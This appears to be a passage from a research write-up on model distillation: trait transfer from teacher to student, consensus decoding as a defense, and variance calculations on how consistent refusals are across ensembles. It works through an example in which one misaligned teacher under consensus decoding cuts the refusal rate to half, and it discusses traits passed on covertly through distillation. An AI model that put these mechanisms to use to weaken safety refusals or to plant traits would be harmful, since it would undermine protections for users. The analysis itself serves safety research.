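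Tang and colleagues' results also bear on path dependence. In the experiments with numbers, transfer between a teacher and student from the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, and the timing of the rise differed between runs. A check before the rise would have missed the susceptibility to transfer, which is consistent with the idea that late training can change a model's properties.

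*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes a way to keep one source's trait out of a student. Its simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability any teacher assigns it, which keeps only what all teachers support. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) credits consensus decoding to Narang and colleagues and notes that the method prevents a model from expressing such traits, but not from learning them from any one dataset.

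Requiring consensus could also let one bad teacher weaken refusals more than a plain average would. Suppose four of five teachers refuse a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the fifth refuses with probability 0.05. Averaging gives a 77% chance of refusal. The consensus rule instead takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each option, which is 0.05 for both refusing and complying, so after rescaling, the ensemble refuses only half the time.

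### What the refusal results imply for an ensemble

Chang and colleagues' correlations give a rough idea of what averaging could do for refusals, if we assume that each model's refusal profile is a sum of independent effects. Models with the same data recipe but different pretraining seeds had a correlation of 0.811, so 81.1% of the variance is common to all of them. Another 17.3% comes from the pretraining run, since sharing the run raised the correlation to 0.984. The remaining 1.6% comes from the post-training seed.

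Now build two ensembles of $K$ models independently, and let each ensemble answer every request with a randomly chosen member. If all members of an ensemble share one pretraining run, the expected correlation between the two ensembles' profiles is

$$\frac{0.811}{0.984+0.016/K}.$$

If every member has its own pretraining run, it is

$$\frac{0.811}{0.811+0.189/K}.$$

| Members | One pretraining run per ensemble | Separate pretraining runs |
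|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.821 | 0.945 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.972 |

Averaging over post-training seeds barely improves consistency when the developer later repeats pretraining. Separate pretraining runs help a lot, but eight runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 120,000 GPU-hours, based on the compute used by Madaan and colleagues. Reward-model ensembles also did better with separate pretraining seeds than with separate fine-tuning seeds.

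None of this makes the ensembles refuse more often. The part of the profile that all runs share includes the prompts on which nearly every model fails, and two large ensembles would agree almost perfectly on those. The calculation also assumes that results from 1-billion-parameter models trained with a single post-training method apply to other model sizes and post-training methods.

Distillation adds a further difficulty because the student also starts from a pretrained model. If distillation completely overrides the effects of the student's own pretraining run, students of two separate eight-member ensembles would have a correlation of 0.97. If those effects remain in addition to what the teachers contribute, the correlation would be about 0.80, no higher than for two single models. The lower figure is plausible because all 150 models in the refusal experiment learned from the same safety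 examples and still kept the differences between their pretraining runs. But soft targets give a student much more information than example answers do, so they might override more of the effects of pretraining.

Chang and colleagues did not distill their models, and Bhojanapalli, Hidey, Zhao and their colleagues retrained students that classified images, parsed commands or sorted news articles. Their results therefore cannot show where between 0.80 and 0.97 a distilled model's refusals would fall. Researchers could test the student's contribution without any new pretraining. DataDecide already includes three pretraining runs for each data recipe, so they could distill one fixed ensemble into a student from each run and compare the students' refusal profiles.
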